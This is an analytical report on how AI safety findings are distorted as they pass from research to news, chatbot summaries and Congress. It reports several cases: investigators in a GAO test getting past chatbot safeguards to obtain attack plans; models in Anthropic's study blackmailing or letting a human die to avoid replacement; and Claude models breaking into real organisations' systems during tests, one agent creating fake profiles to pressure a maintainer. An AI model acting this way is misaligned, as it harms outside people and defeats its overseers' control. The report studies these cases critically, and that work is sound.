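In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues suggested changes to 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For one group of releases, they suggested claims that matched the evidence, such as "may" or "is linked to" for a correlational study. For another, they added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both changes, and a control group got an irrelevant one, such as "drink" instead of "beverage". The press offices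 could refuse the changes. Two researchers who did not know which release belonged to which group then coded the 2,257 resulting news items.

When the team had suggested better-matched claims, 56% of news headlines fitted the evidence, compared with 52% when it had not, a statistically significant difference. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60% respectively, and the difference was not significant. The researchers found a much larger gap when they ignored the random groups and sorted releases by their final content. Headlines then fitted the evidence 60% of the time after a well-matched release and 32% after a poorly matched one. This comparison is again correlational, since a press office that accepts cautious wording may also be promoting a different sort of study.

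The four-point difference probably understates how much wording matters, because the trial changed the wording of so few releases. The team had planned to correct the claims in 144 releases, but 55 already matched the evidence, 30 made no causal claim, and press offices rejected the suggestions for 24, so only 35 changed. Most of the control releases also matched the evidence well already, which fits the trend that Bratton, Adams and colleagues describe in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020). The trial is good evidence that a release can make headlines more accurate, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

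### Where AI findings grow

Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for AI safety, from papers and system cards to news stories. The study by Wührl and colleagues included computer science, but it compared findings directly with news and tweets, so it cannot show at which step in between a finding changed. Authors add some of the exaggeration themselves, since about half of the abstracts in the *Frontier Lag* audit already made claims about AI in general.

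The health results may not apply directly to AI safety. A university press office promotes a paper that a journal's reviewers have usually checked. An AI company often tests and sells the model and writes both its system card and its announcement, so there may be no independent text against which to measure exaggeration.

Several of the cases in earlier sections resemble the health pattern. Tech.co took the phrase "of the time" from UC Riverside's press office, and journalists tended to print rates when an announcement supplied them, as OpenAI's did and NIST's did not. Other cases don't fit the pattern, since Tech.co's writer and Kenneth Payne each changed the base of a percentage themselves. This report includes these examples because something interesting happened to the numbers, so they can't be used to estimate how often either kind occurs.

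### Four chatbots and the word "failed"

In November 2026, many newsrooms summarised *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) within about a day, so it is possible to compare what each changed. The document came from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI. Investigators tried to obtain attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two to a bomb scenario and two to an electrical grid scenario.

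Each chatbot gave the investigators detailed information in under 12 hours. After consulting experts and doing its own checks, GAO judged the information sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. It did not reveal which chatbot had produced which plan. In all four tests, the investigators' prompts triggered safeguards, leading to responses such as refusals, deleted information or a suspended account, but the investigators got round them each time.

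GAO strengthened its own wording before any journalist saw it. In the report's highlights, GAO wrote that the chatbots produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", but in the short summary on its website, it wrote that its prompts had "produced verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm".

The same web summary includes the important caveat that the information "wasn't new". GAO added that the chatbots had assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. That may well be right, but it compares the chatbots with people working without one, and GAO doesn't mention such a group in its outline of its method.

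The press mostly got the facts right, but outlets differed in how early they mentioned the safeguards. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentioned them in its headline and said in its second paragraph that the investigators had bypassed them. It also reported that the investigators had tested each platform once. Mascaro's Associated Press story, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), did not describe an initial refusal until its fourteenth paragraph. A reader who stopped before then would know only that the chatbots had made plans "when prompted by investigators".

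"Gets platforms to plan" at least implies that the watchdog had to make an effort. CBS News' headline, *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, which continues with "when asked to", loses that implication. The summary line under it follows Mascaro's opening sentence almost word for word, so CBS seems to have had the same story and made it less accurate in the headline. Adams and colleagues coded headlines separately from the text for this reason. A sub-editor, who is one step further from the source than the reporter, normally writes the headline.

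The summary line of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) says that the guardrails "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing plans. This is accurate because it specifies what the guardrails failed to do. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) makes a claim about AI as a whole, but the claim is about ability, so a single success can support it. Its summary line adds that investigators could bypass the safeguards.

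The boldest version came from GAO itself. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, as saying of the investigators' success that "in this case, those safeguards didn't work". He is right if a safeguard is meant to keep dangerous information from someone determined to get it. Without context, though, "didn't work" suggests that the chatbots never detected anything wrong.

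Readers who hear only that the safeguards failed may conclude that anyone can type a request for a bomb plan and receive one, while those who hear only that the safeguards were triggered may conclude that the public is safe. The difference also affects what a lawmaker might want companies to do. Since the chatbots detected something in all four tests, it may be more useful to ask what a platform should do when a user keeps going after it has refused a dangerous request than to call for better detection.

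Other details also changed. FedScoop reported two plans to attack the grid with drones, but GAO had listed one with a drone and one with firearms. Hassan said that a terrorist could get "a concrete playbook for how to carry out a deadly attack" in less than 12 hours, though GAO had warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Mascaro was unusual in reporting mistakes in the plans. One had roads in the wrong place, and at another location high walls would have made the targets hard to see.

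Four successes in four tests is a striking result, but the sample is small. By Wilson's method, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 51% for investigators like these. For any one chatbot, which was tested only once, the lower limit is 21%. The small sample hardly weakens the evidence that the thing can be done, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank the companies, which is impossible anyway because GAO withheld the names.

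The companies counted individual responses or prompts, while GAO counted whole tests. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in its letter to GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is 0.9% of responses, from a test that GAO counted as one success out of one. An unnamed company told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third a redirection to something less harmful. Walsh replied that this was "almost showing off their safeguards". If this company was also OpenAI, its rounded figures left out the three bad responses.

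The share of acceptable responses is a fair measure of how a chatbot treats each message but a poor measure of security, because someone planning an attack may need only a few of the answers. The companies also said they had improved their products since the spring. Mascaro reported that Anthropic took the finding seriously but could not verify it, and that Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Both are reasonable points about what GAO showed, but neither is evidence that the same attempt would fail now.

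### Chatbots as summarisers

Many people now learn about studies from chatbot summaries rather than newspapers. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested how well chatbots summarize research by comparing 4,900 summaries from ten language models with the original texts, which came from leading science and medical journals.

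They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it broadened the original conclusion in any of three ways. It could drop the limits on who or what the finding applied to, so that a result about some patients became a result about patients in general. It could change the past tense to the present, so that a treatment that "was effective" in a trial became one that "is effective". Or it could turn a description into a recommendation. The memo about the invented Heron 2 did all three, with its claim that "AI systems falsify records" and its advice to keep AI away from public databases.

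Six of the ten models systematically exaggerated in this way. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of summaries. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones and reported that the models were nearly five times more likely to generalise broadly. That wording slightly exaggerates their result, which was an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of the human summaries had been too broad, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the chatbots' summaries were too broad, which is less than three times as many.

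When the researchers told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the summaries were nearly twice as likely to overgeneralise as when they simply asked for a summary. The reason isn't clear, but the instruction may produce a more authoritative tone, with confident general statements in place of qualified ones. A legislator's assistant who adds "be accurate" to a request for a summary may not get a more accurate one.

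These results have two major limitations. The texts were not about AI safety, where the most important details are often the test conditions rather than, as in medical research, the patients. All ten models are also old by late-2026 standards, so their rates should not be quoted as rates for current chatbots. More capable models might keep more of the qualifications, but the trend among these ten gives no reason to assume they will.

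A newer system summarized the GAO tests well. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026) compares 11 outlets' coverage and was written by one AI model and checked by another. Its 60-second version included that safeguards activated before investigators circumvented them, that each platform was tested only once, and that the details were not new. Most of the human headlines included less, though a headline has far less room. The site also checks its quotations against the sources, which an ordinary chatbot answer may not do, and one good summary is weak evidence of how good the average one is.

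### Who gains from a bigger or smaller number

A company that sells a model has an obvious reason to prefer a figure like 3 in 325. It may also have a reason to publicise some dangers, because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. Safety researchers need funders and lawmakers to take risks seriously, and a member of Anthropic's team openly said they had policymakers in mind for the blackmail study. Firms that test models for a living get attention from alarming results, but those results might displease developers who are potential clients.

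Advocacy groups can pick from what others have published, as ControlAI did with the clip about blackmail, and opponents of regulation can pick out caveats in the same way. Journalists want readers and have little time. Sumner and colleagues blamed exaggerated health news mainly on that pressure combined with universities' growing need to promote themselves.

However, exaggeration may bring less attention than people expect. In the 2014 study, newspapers covered 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without. The differences for exaggerated advice and for exaggerated claims from non-human studies were equally small, and chance could explain all three. Releases with a caveat about cause and effect were, if anything, covered more often than those without (69% against 51%), though few had one. Adams and colleagues later found that 55% of releases were covered whether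 or not they had suggested claims that better matched the evidence.

Press officers who cut caveats for fear of losing coverage probably make their releases less accurate without getting more coverage, at least in health. Leading AI companies may have even less need to exaggerate, because many journalists will cover their new models however the announcement is worded. A small research group with a new test has to compete harder for coverage, and nobody has measured whether a frightening title helps.

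Accusations of publicity-seeking are aimed mainly at the AI companies, and David Sacks and the Internet Governance Project have both accused Anthropic of it. Warning that a model schemes to save itself could plausibly help a company by making the model sound cunning and the company sound responsible. If lawmakers respond with expensive rules, a large company can also afford them more easily than a small rival can.

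Defenders reply that disclosure hurts the company that does it. The headlines of May 2025 named Claude because Anthropic had tested it and published the result, not because it was the worst model. Gemini 2.5 Flash did just as badly in the June study. Anthropic also published Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Opus 4, which would be hard to use in an advertisement.

Both sides can be right, because disclosing a danger can hurt a company with some people and help it with others. A bank choosing a customer-service agent may be put off by the word "blackmail", while an investor may be impressed by it. But if companies disclosed dangers mainly as publicity, to look powerful, they would publish dramatic failures and leave out dull ones. Anthropic has published dull ones too, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's hijacking results, and it disclosed the training that made two models' good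 blackmail scores less impressive.

That is evidence that publicity isn't the whole explanation, but only for results that a company chose to release. Outsiders usually can't compare these with those it withheld. Government tests like GAO's avoid this problem because the companies neither chose the scenarios nor knew about the tests in advance. Some incentives remain, since GAO's investigators were looking for a way to misuse the chatbots at the request of a senator who was preparing hearings on AI.

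## What reaches lawmakers and the public

Congress publishes hearing transcripts, written testimony and many of its members' letters, so anyone can compare a laboratory's wording with what a lawmaker later said. It is much harder to find out whether a finding changed a decision, because officials may quote a result after they have already made up their minds, or act on one without ever saying so in public.

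### The blackmail result in a House hearing

On 25 June 2025, days after Anthropic published its blackmail study of 16 models, its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, appeared before the House committee on competition with China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he described the fictional company, the emails about a replacement and the executive's affair. He wrote that Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail "in some scenarios", and that Anthropic had elicited this in an "extreme experimental situation" and did not yet see it in the real world.

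He gave no percentages, which was probably wise, since few committee members would have known that the researchers had rewritten the prompts to make blackmail more likely. But he overstated how widespread the behaviour was when he wrote that models from every major laboratory behave similarly when tested. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, blackmailed nobody in the main conditions.

Clark's policy argument went beyond what the experiment showed. He called the blackmail emblematic of a risk that America can manage at home but not in China, and his first recommendation was stronger controls on chip exports. But the model in his example was American, and it had attempted blackmail more often than China's DeepSeek-R1. Later Claude models scored zero, which partly supports Clark's confidence, but nobody knew that in June 2025. His other proposal, that the government invest in its own capacity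 to test for such behaviour, follows more naturally from the study.

Clark repeated both caveats when he spoke. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), also records how two members interpreted the study.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, described an AI named Alex and a human named Kyle who wanted to replace it. He said that when Alex had the chance to let Kyle die, it "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark answered that Anthropic puts its models into edge-case scenarios and that the models "sometimes" take such actions. When Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, Clark said yes.

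Krishnamoorthi called it an experiment but described Alex as a single AI that made a single choice. In the study, Alex was a role that every model played, and Opus 4 cancelled the emergency call in 65% of runs. Only Clark's "sometimes" indicated that the models did not always do this, and he dropped it when he had to answer yes or no.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail in one of Clark's newsletters. He was unsure which model it concerned ("I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude") and mixed up two companies, but then correctly attributed the blackmail to Claude. He stressed that it was an experiment, but still said he was concerned that his own computer could turn on him and use his banking data. He asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

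Dunn's question suggests that a caveat alone may not prevent misunderstanding. He knew the setting was artificial but still drew a conclusion about his computer, perhaps because nobody had told him which features of the setting mattered. Clark could have explained that Opus 4 controlled a company's email, faced replacement that day and had nobody to appeal to. Instead he told Dunn not to worry because AI companies do this research and publish it openly, although publishing a fault doesn't make it less common.

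thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, made much the same objection, agreeing that Dunn need not worry for now but noting that Clark had not explained why. The post also quotes an account by the commentator Peter Wildeford, which correctly places the blackmail in a test scenario but garbles what came next. Wildeford wrote that Dunn had asked about a paper on "sleeper agents" that could act normally for months before activating. In the transcript, the months come from Dunn, who asked whether Chinese AI could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark replied that Anthropic's research had produced models that change their behaviour in response to a trigger word or phrase. The only month he mentioned was the time one of his teams would need to test a model for this. After that answer, Dunn told him, "I am not sure I feel a lot better".

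There is little sign that the blackmail study changed anyone's position at the hearing. In his opening statement, before Clark testified, Krishnamoorthi announced a bill to stop federal agencies using Chinese and Russian models, and said he was working on another to require advanced AI to be aligned with human values. He justified the first by the danger of sending data to China. To support the second, he played a film clip of a rogue AI army and cited a report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker. The study may have strengthened his views, but he was already pursuing both bills when he asked about Alex.

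### Refusals counted out of 24

A less dramatic result from the same testimony lost more of its meaning. Anthropic had asked several models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's R1-0528 refused 4 of them, and the two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Clark included the total number of questions with these counts, so readers could see that the Claude models had answered about half of them.

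Representative Haley Stevens sent Clark written questions after the hearing. In one, she contrasted DeepSeek with "U.S. models like Claude", which she said "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark repeated the counts of 4, 13 and 12 in his reply (*Questions for the Record*, 2025) but did not tell her that her premise was wrong.

The difference between the companies is probably real. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, a gap of 4 against 12 or wider would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But "consistently" makes the American models sound much safer than they were. In his June testimony, Clark had referred to an expected refusal threshold of 50% for questions this dangerous, and one of the Claude models only just reached it. A lawmaker who relied on Stevens's sentence might demand better safeguards from DeepSeek but not from Anthropic.

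Clark had oversimplified too. At the hearing he said that DeepSeek aligns its models with Communist Party doctrine and "does not do safety interventions beyond that". Four refusals in 24 is a poor record, but it suggests that some safeguard in the model sometimes worked. In a more careful written reply to Stevens, he said that the R1 models did not have capabilities that would create materially new national security risks. This qualification matters because Stevens had asked about an urgent threat, and a model that will answer anything is dangerous only if its answers are good.

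Krishnamoorthi had made the same comparison with a poster. His staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek's model for a blog post promoting anorexia or bulimia. Claude refused, while DeepSeek's model complied. One request can show that DeepSeek's model sometimes complies, but not that Claude reliably refuses.

### War games and nuclear launch

Kenneth Payne's war-game study also reached at least one member of Congress. The member, who sits on the foreign affairs committee, reposted coverage of the study, which annoyed Payne's forum critic. The repost is weak evidence of influence, since the member may have read only the headline.

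In March 2026, weeks after the headlines, Senator Slotkin's office summarised a bill to prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons (*AI Guardrails Act*, 2026). The office argues that some decisions must stay under human control "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", and that only the Commander in Chief should decide on a nuclear launch. This argument doesn't depend on how often Payne's models used nuclear weapons, although a reader could easily assume that the study inspired the bill.

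In September, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey urged President Trump to seek a commitment from China's leader, Xi Jinping, that humans would control nuclear launches. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). They said the principle already governs American policy. Lieu and Markey had introduced a bill on the same subject in 2023, so their position can't have come from a study published three years later.

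The 95% figure has also appeared in arguments for more military AI. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* reported that AI used nuclear weapons "in 95% of simulated conflicts". This correctly presents the figure as a share of simulated conflicts, but attributes the result to AI in general. The piece then argued that computers must not decide on nuclear use, but that the military should integrate language models for other purposes. A more precise account of the games would probably not have changed that conclusion.

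AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) complained that policymakers are so fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats. If so, the coverage would do harm even if every headline were correct. But the article repeated the familiar mistake about what the 95% figure is a percentage of, writing that models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". It also defended the accuracy of a New York Post headline that called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Language models played both sides in all 21 games, so the games produced no human rate to compare with theirs.

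The blog post *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* raises a possible link between the timing of the coverage and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in late February 2026 over the military's use of its models. According to the post, the paper attracted no significant coverage for nine days. King's College London then publicised it on the day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and, by the post's account, several outlets had run the 95% figure by the time the government acted against the company three days later. This sequence is a little uncertain, because the university dates its release 27 February, the day the government acted.

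The dispute had a more direct cause. Amodei wanted limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and The Washington Post reported that this led officials to label Anthropic a national security risk. Headlines about nuclear games appeared around the same time and may have influenced the dispute, but the timing alone is not evidence that they did.

### The export controls of June 2026

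One government decision does seem to have followed from a safety finding. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Friday evening it had taken the model offline, along with the more advanced Mythos 5, to comply with a government order to keep foreign nationals from using them. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

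Congress did not impose the controls. The order came from the Trump administration, and officials and other unnamed sources gave reporters several reasons for it:

- Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House on Thursday that people could get round Fable's safeguards. Officials then spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said that the administration had asked for its feedback.
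- The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed a report, based on one unnamed person, that the controls were partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5.
- A senior official blamed the company's response to the government's concerns, which the official called reckless, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

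The administration may have acted for all of these reasons. The Washington Post reported that the administration had also considered export controls some weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. It held off when Anthropic withdrew that access.

Jassy's warning comes closest in this episode to a safety finding that changed a decision, but outsiders can't tell whether it reached the White House accurately. "The safeguards can be bypassed" could mean that a team of experts succeeded once after a week, or that anyone could do it by pasting in a sentence. The seriousness of a bypass also depends on what the model then produced. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, and Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the security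 concern. The company called the affair a misunderstanding, which may be true, but it had an obvious interest in saying so.

Lawmakers got involved afterwards, mostly to question the administration. A summary claiming that they used Anthropic's own risk disclosures to argue for an export ban would reverse their role. The Washington Post reported on a letter in which a group of lawmakers demanded answers about the restrictions and raised the prospect of "similar restrictions in the future". In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days and to work with Congress on a public, technically grounded framework for evaluating frontier models. They wanted to leave room for intervention, arguing that clear standards would let the government act quickly "when genuine risks arise".

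By then the administration had already relaxed part of the order. In late June, Reddie (2026) reported in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. Outsiders don't know what the original concern was, so they can't judge whether those safeguards address it.

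A letter from US Representative Latta's office on fixing software flaws found by AI cites Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had discovered remained unpatched. The letter gives the figure's date and source, and applies it only to the flaws Anthropic found, not to all software flaws. A reader could still mistake the figure for a measure of neglect. Anthropic was announcing recent discoveries, and a count taken that day does little to show how quickly programmers will fix them.

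### Intrusions into real systems

On 10 August 2026, 22 members of the House wrote to Amodei about intrusions that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July. The letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), is among the most precise uses lawmakers have made of a safety disclosure. It says that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, with the first intrusion in April. It identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the outside evaluator as Irregular.

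The testers had told the models they had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected, so the models attacked real organisations during what was supposed to be a sealed exercise. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products, and they did not exploit any previously unknown flaw. The letter includes both of these facts, which a more alarming version would probably have omitted.

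The letter also describes a separate case that UK AISI, the British institute, disclosed on 4 August. Agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test. One reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

These incidents are a different kind of evidence from the blackmail runs, which involved a fictional person, Kyle Johnson, and could show at most what a model would do if a similar situation arose. The intrusions actually happened and affected outsiders' systems. Sacks's objection that nobody had seen the behaviour outside a laboratory therefore does not apply to them, although they involved hacking rather than blackmail and began inside a test.

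The three intrusions happened during security exercises with the models' usual safeguards off, which few customers can arrange, so they don't measure ordinary use either. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many test runs had an open connection and how many of those stayed within bounds. The House members seem to have understood this, since they asked how many times in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised environment, and whether each case occurred in training, testing or everyday work.

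In several other questions, they asked for details that summaries tend to lose: the wording of the tasks, the scoring incentives, the tools available to the models, and whether the models were the same versions the public uses. They also challenged Anthropic's explanation. The company had classed the incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures, because the models thought the internet access was simulated. The members pointed out that this explanation seemed to rest on what the models had written in their reasoning, and that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether anyone had rerun the tests under different conditions to check.

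In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported a fourth intrusion and judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. It is unknown whether the letter contributed to this change of view, since Anthropic had its own reasons to keep investigating.

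The letter was not neutral. It raised the possibility of negligence and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails before any answers had been received. But readers who disagree with all of that can still learn from it what happened, to which models and under what conditions.

### News coverage and public opinion

Most people will never read a letter like that, so what they know about AI risk depends more on which stories the press runs. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied this in 31,252 online articles from 115 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used AI to pick out the 20,935 articles that described an effect of AI, good or bad, and then to sort the harmful effects by type.

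Overall, news outlets covered social, economic and environmental risks the most, though Indian and Israeli outlets covered them much less than outlets in the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning outlets concentrated on social, economic and environmental harm. Two Americans could therefore read only accurate articles and still form quite different ideas of the main danger.

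Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, mostly because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. The sample ends in October 2024, so it excludes coverage of the blackmail tests and the nuclear games. They measured what outlets published rather than what readers believed, though they cite earlier work in which coverage influenced opinion, especially about new technologies.

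Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as bias.

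The headlines differed in subject rather than in accuracy, so the study doesn't show how distortion affects readers. To measure that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read either an accurate summary of a finding or a distorted one, then compare their beliefs and their support for a policy. One group might read that Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs of a scenario designed to provoke it, and the other that Claude blackmails people 96% of the time.

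Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose the distorted version raises support for a new AI law from 50% to 55%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

With only 200 people in each group, researchers would detect the effect in about one study in six. The other five could easily lead to headlines saying that exaggeration makes no difference.

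## How researchers could report results so that summaries stay accurate

Researchers can't control how headline writers or chatbots summarize a finding, but they can make the accurate version the easiest one to copy. When OpenAI reported a 30-fold reduction in covert actions, it also gave the underlying rates, and reporters repeated them. NIST's announcement of a 12-fold difference in hijacking included no rates for reporters to repeat.

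### A rule for each kind of loss

| What tends to disappear | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rates behind a ratio | Both rates, then the ratio | Covert actions by o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of test runs, about 33-fold. |
| The base | A count, and what it counts | At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 20 of 21 games. |
| The test conditions | The main condition, in the same sentence as the rate | In a scenario that researchers had revised to provoke harm, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. |
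| The other results | The range or average beside the highlighted figure | Blackmail rates for the 16 models ran from about 0% to 96%, with an average of 62%. |
| The model version | Exact model, settings and test date | In 2024, GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when it reasoned step by step and 87.2% when it answered directly. |

These sentences are not much longer than the misleading ones. Choosing which test condition to include is hard, because a scenario has dozens. The best choice is the condition whose removal would change the rate most. In the blackmail study, that was the goal conflict for GPT-4.1, but Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail when it faced only the threat of replacement.

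Reporting the other results helps most when researchers chose their tests before seeing the outcomes. Medical researchers register their main outcomes in advance for this reason. Published outcomes still differ in important ways from registered ones, often in favour of statistically significant results, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials. But readers can compare the two lists. If an AI developer published its list of tests before running them, readers could also see which tests were missing from its report.

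### What the existing checklists require

Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited how far academic papers lag behind the best AI models, also proposed a checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its 13 items fall into four groups:

- **The model:** its exact version, the provider and means of access, and the dates of the test.
- **The claim:** the model's tier within its family and the reason for choosing it, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and what the researchers compared the model with.
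- **The configuration:** reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, surrounding software and prompting strategy.
- **The evidence:** sampling settings and the number of runs per item, and whether the conclusion fits the results.

Most papers could report the three core items, which are the exact model version, the kind of claim and the reasoning mode, in about two sentences. The kind of claim has to fit the model tested, so researchers who tested the small GPT-5.4 mini could draw conclusions about models in everyday use but not about the best that AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit any of the three items. However, VERSIO-AI is still a proposal, and its separate specification lists different grounds for rejection, namely a missing version or a missing test date. Both lists should include the test date, because a company can change a product's safeguards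 without changing the product's name.

STREAM, a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, covers how a test worked in more detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Under the standard, a developer should report an example question, the number of questions and runs, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, a measure of uncertainty and a comparison such as human experts' scores.

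The most demanding STREAM criteria are about interpretation. Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how long their staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

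Yu and colleagues ended their review of 210 safety benchmarks with a checklist of 37 items, each labeled by how much effort it takes. One of the easiest is to write "observed rate" or "failure frequency" and keep "probability" for estimates calibrated to real use. Others are to record the access date, settings, system prompt and version of the AI judge, and to list the risks a benchmark does not cover. For example, researchers whose benchmark tests only single messages should say that it excludes manipulation over a long conversation.

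Medicine has an older standard, CONSORT, which dates from 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current 30-item version. CONSORT guidelines recommend reporting both the relative and the absolute effect for any yes-or-no outcome. An AI judge that marks each run 1 or 0 also records a yes-or-no outcome. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the 2010 version, explains why both effects should be reported. Relative effects tend to be more stable between groups at different risk, but on their own they can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare.

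That guide includes a model sentence from a trial of two stomach drugs. In one group, 2,459 of 13,415 patients (18.3%) died in hospital by day 90, compared with 2,333 of 13,356 (17.5%) in the other. The risk ratio was 1.05 and the absolute difference was 0.93 percentage points, slightly more than subtraction gives, presumably because of statistical adjustment. A journalist could still write "5% more deaths", but the model sentence also includes the absolute difference and its confidence interval, which just includes zero.

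| | VERSIO-AI | STREAM | Yu and colleagues | CONSORT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | What the model was compared with | Human or other baseline | Coverage of earlier benchmarks | Relative and absolute effects |
| Base | Runs per item | Number of questions and runs | No specific item | Participants analysed in each group |
| Test conditions | Tools, software and prompts | Safeguards and prompting methods | Source and realism of prompts | Setting and treatment as delivered |
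| Other results | No specific item | Results under other conditions | Risks not covered | Changes to planned outcomes |
| Model version | Version, dates and reasoning mode | Exact version | Access date and settings | Not applicable |

The AI checklists are weakest at preventing selective reporting. A developer could meet every criterion for each test it publishes and still leave out a test with embarrassing results. None of the checklists requires the test conditions to appear in the same sentence as the rate, even though summaries often repeat only one sentence.

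### What an error bar covers

An error bar can itself mislead if nobody explains it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, wrote a statistical guide for researchers who test language models, so that they can calculate how precise their results are. A checklist for authors in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) covers what to tell the reader. Authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation is the spread of individual results, while the standard error is the uncertainty in their average:

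standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n

With 100 results, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will be wrong by a factor of ten. The checklist also includes a warning against symmetrical error bars that extend to impossible values, such as the 104% that the textbook formula gives for Payne's war games.

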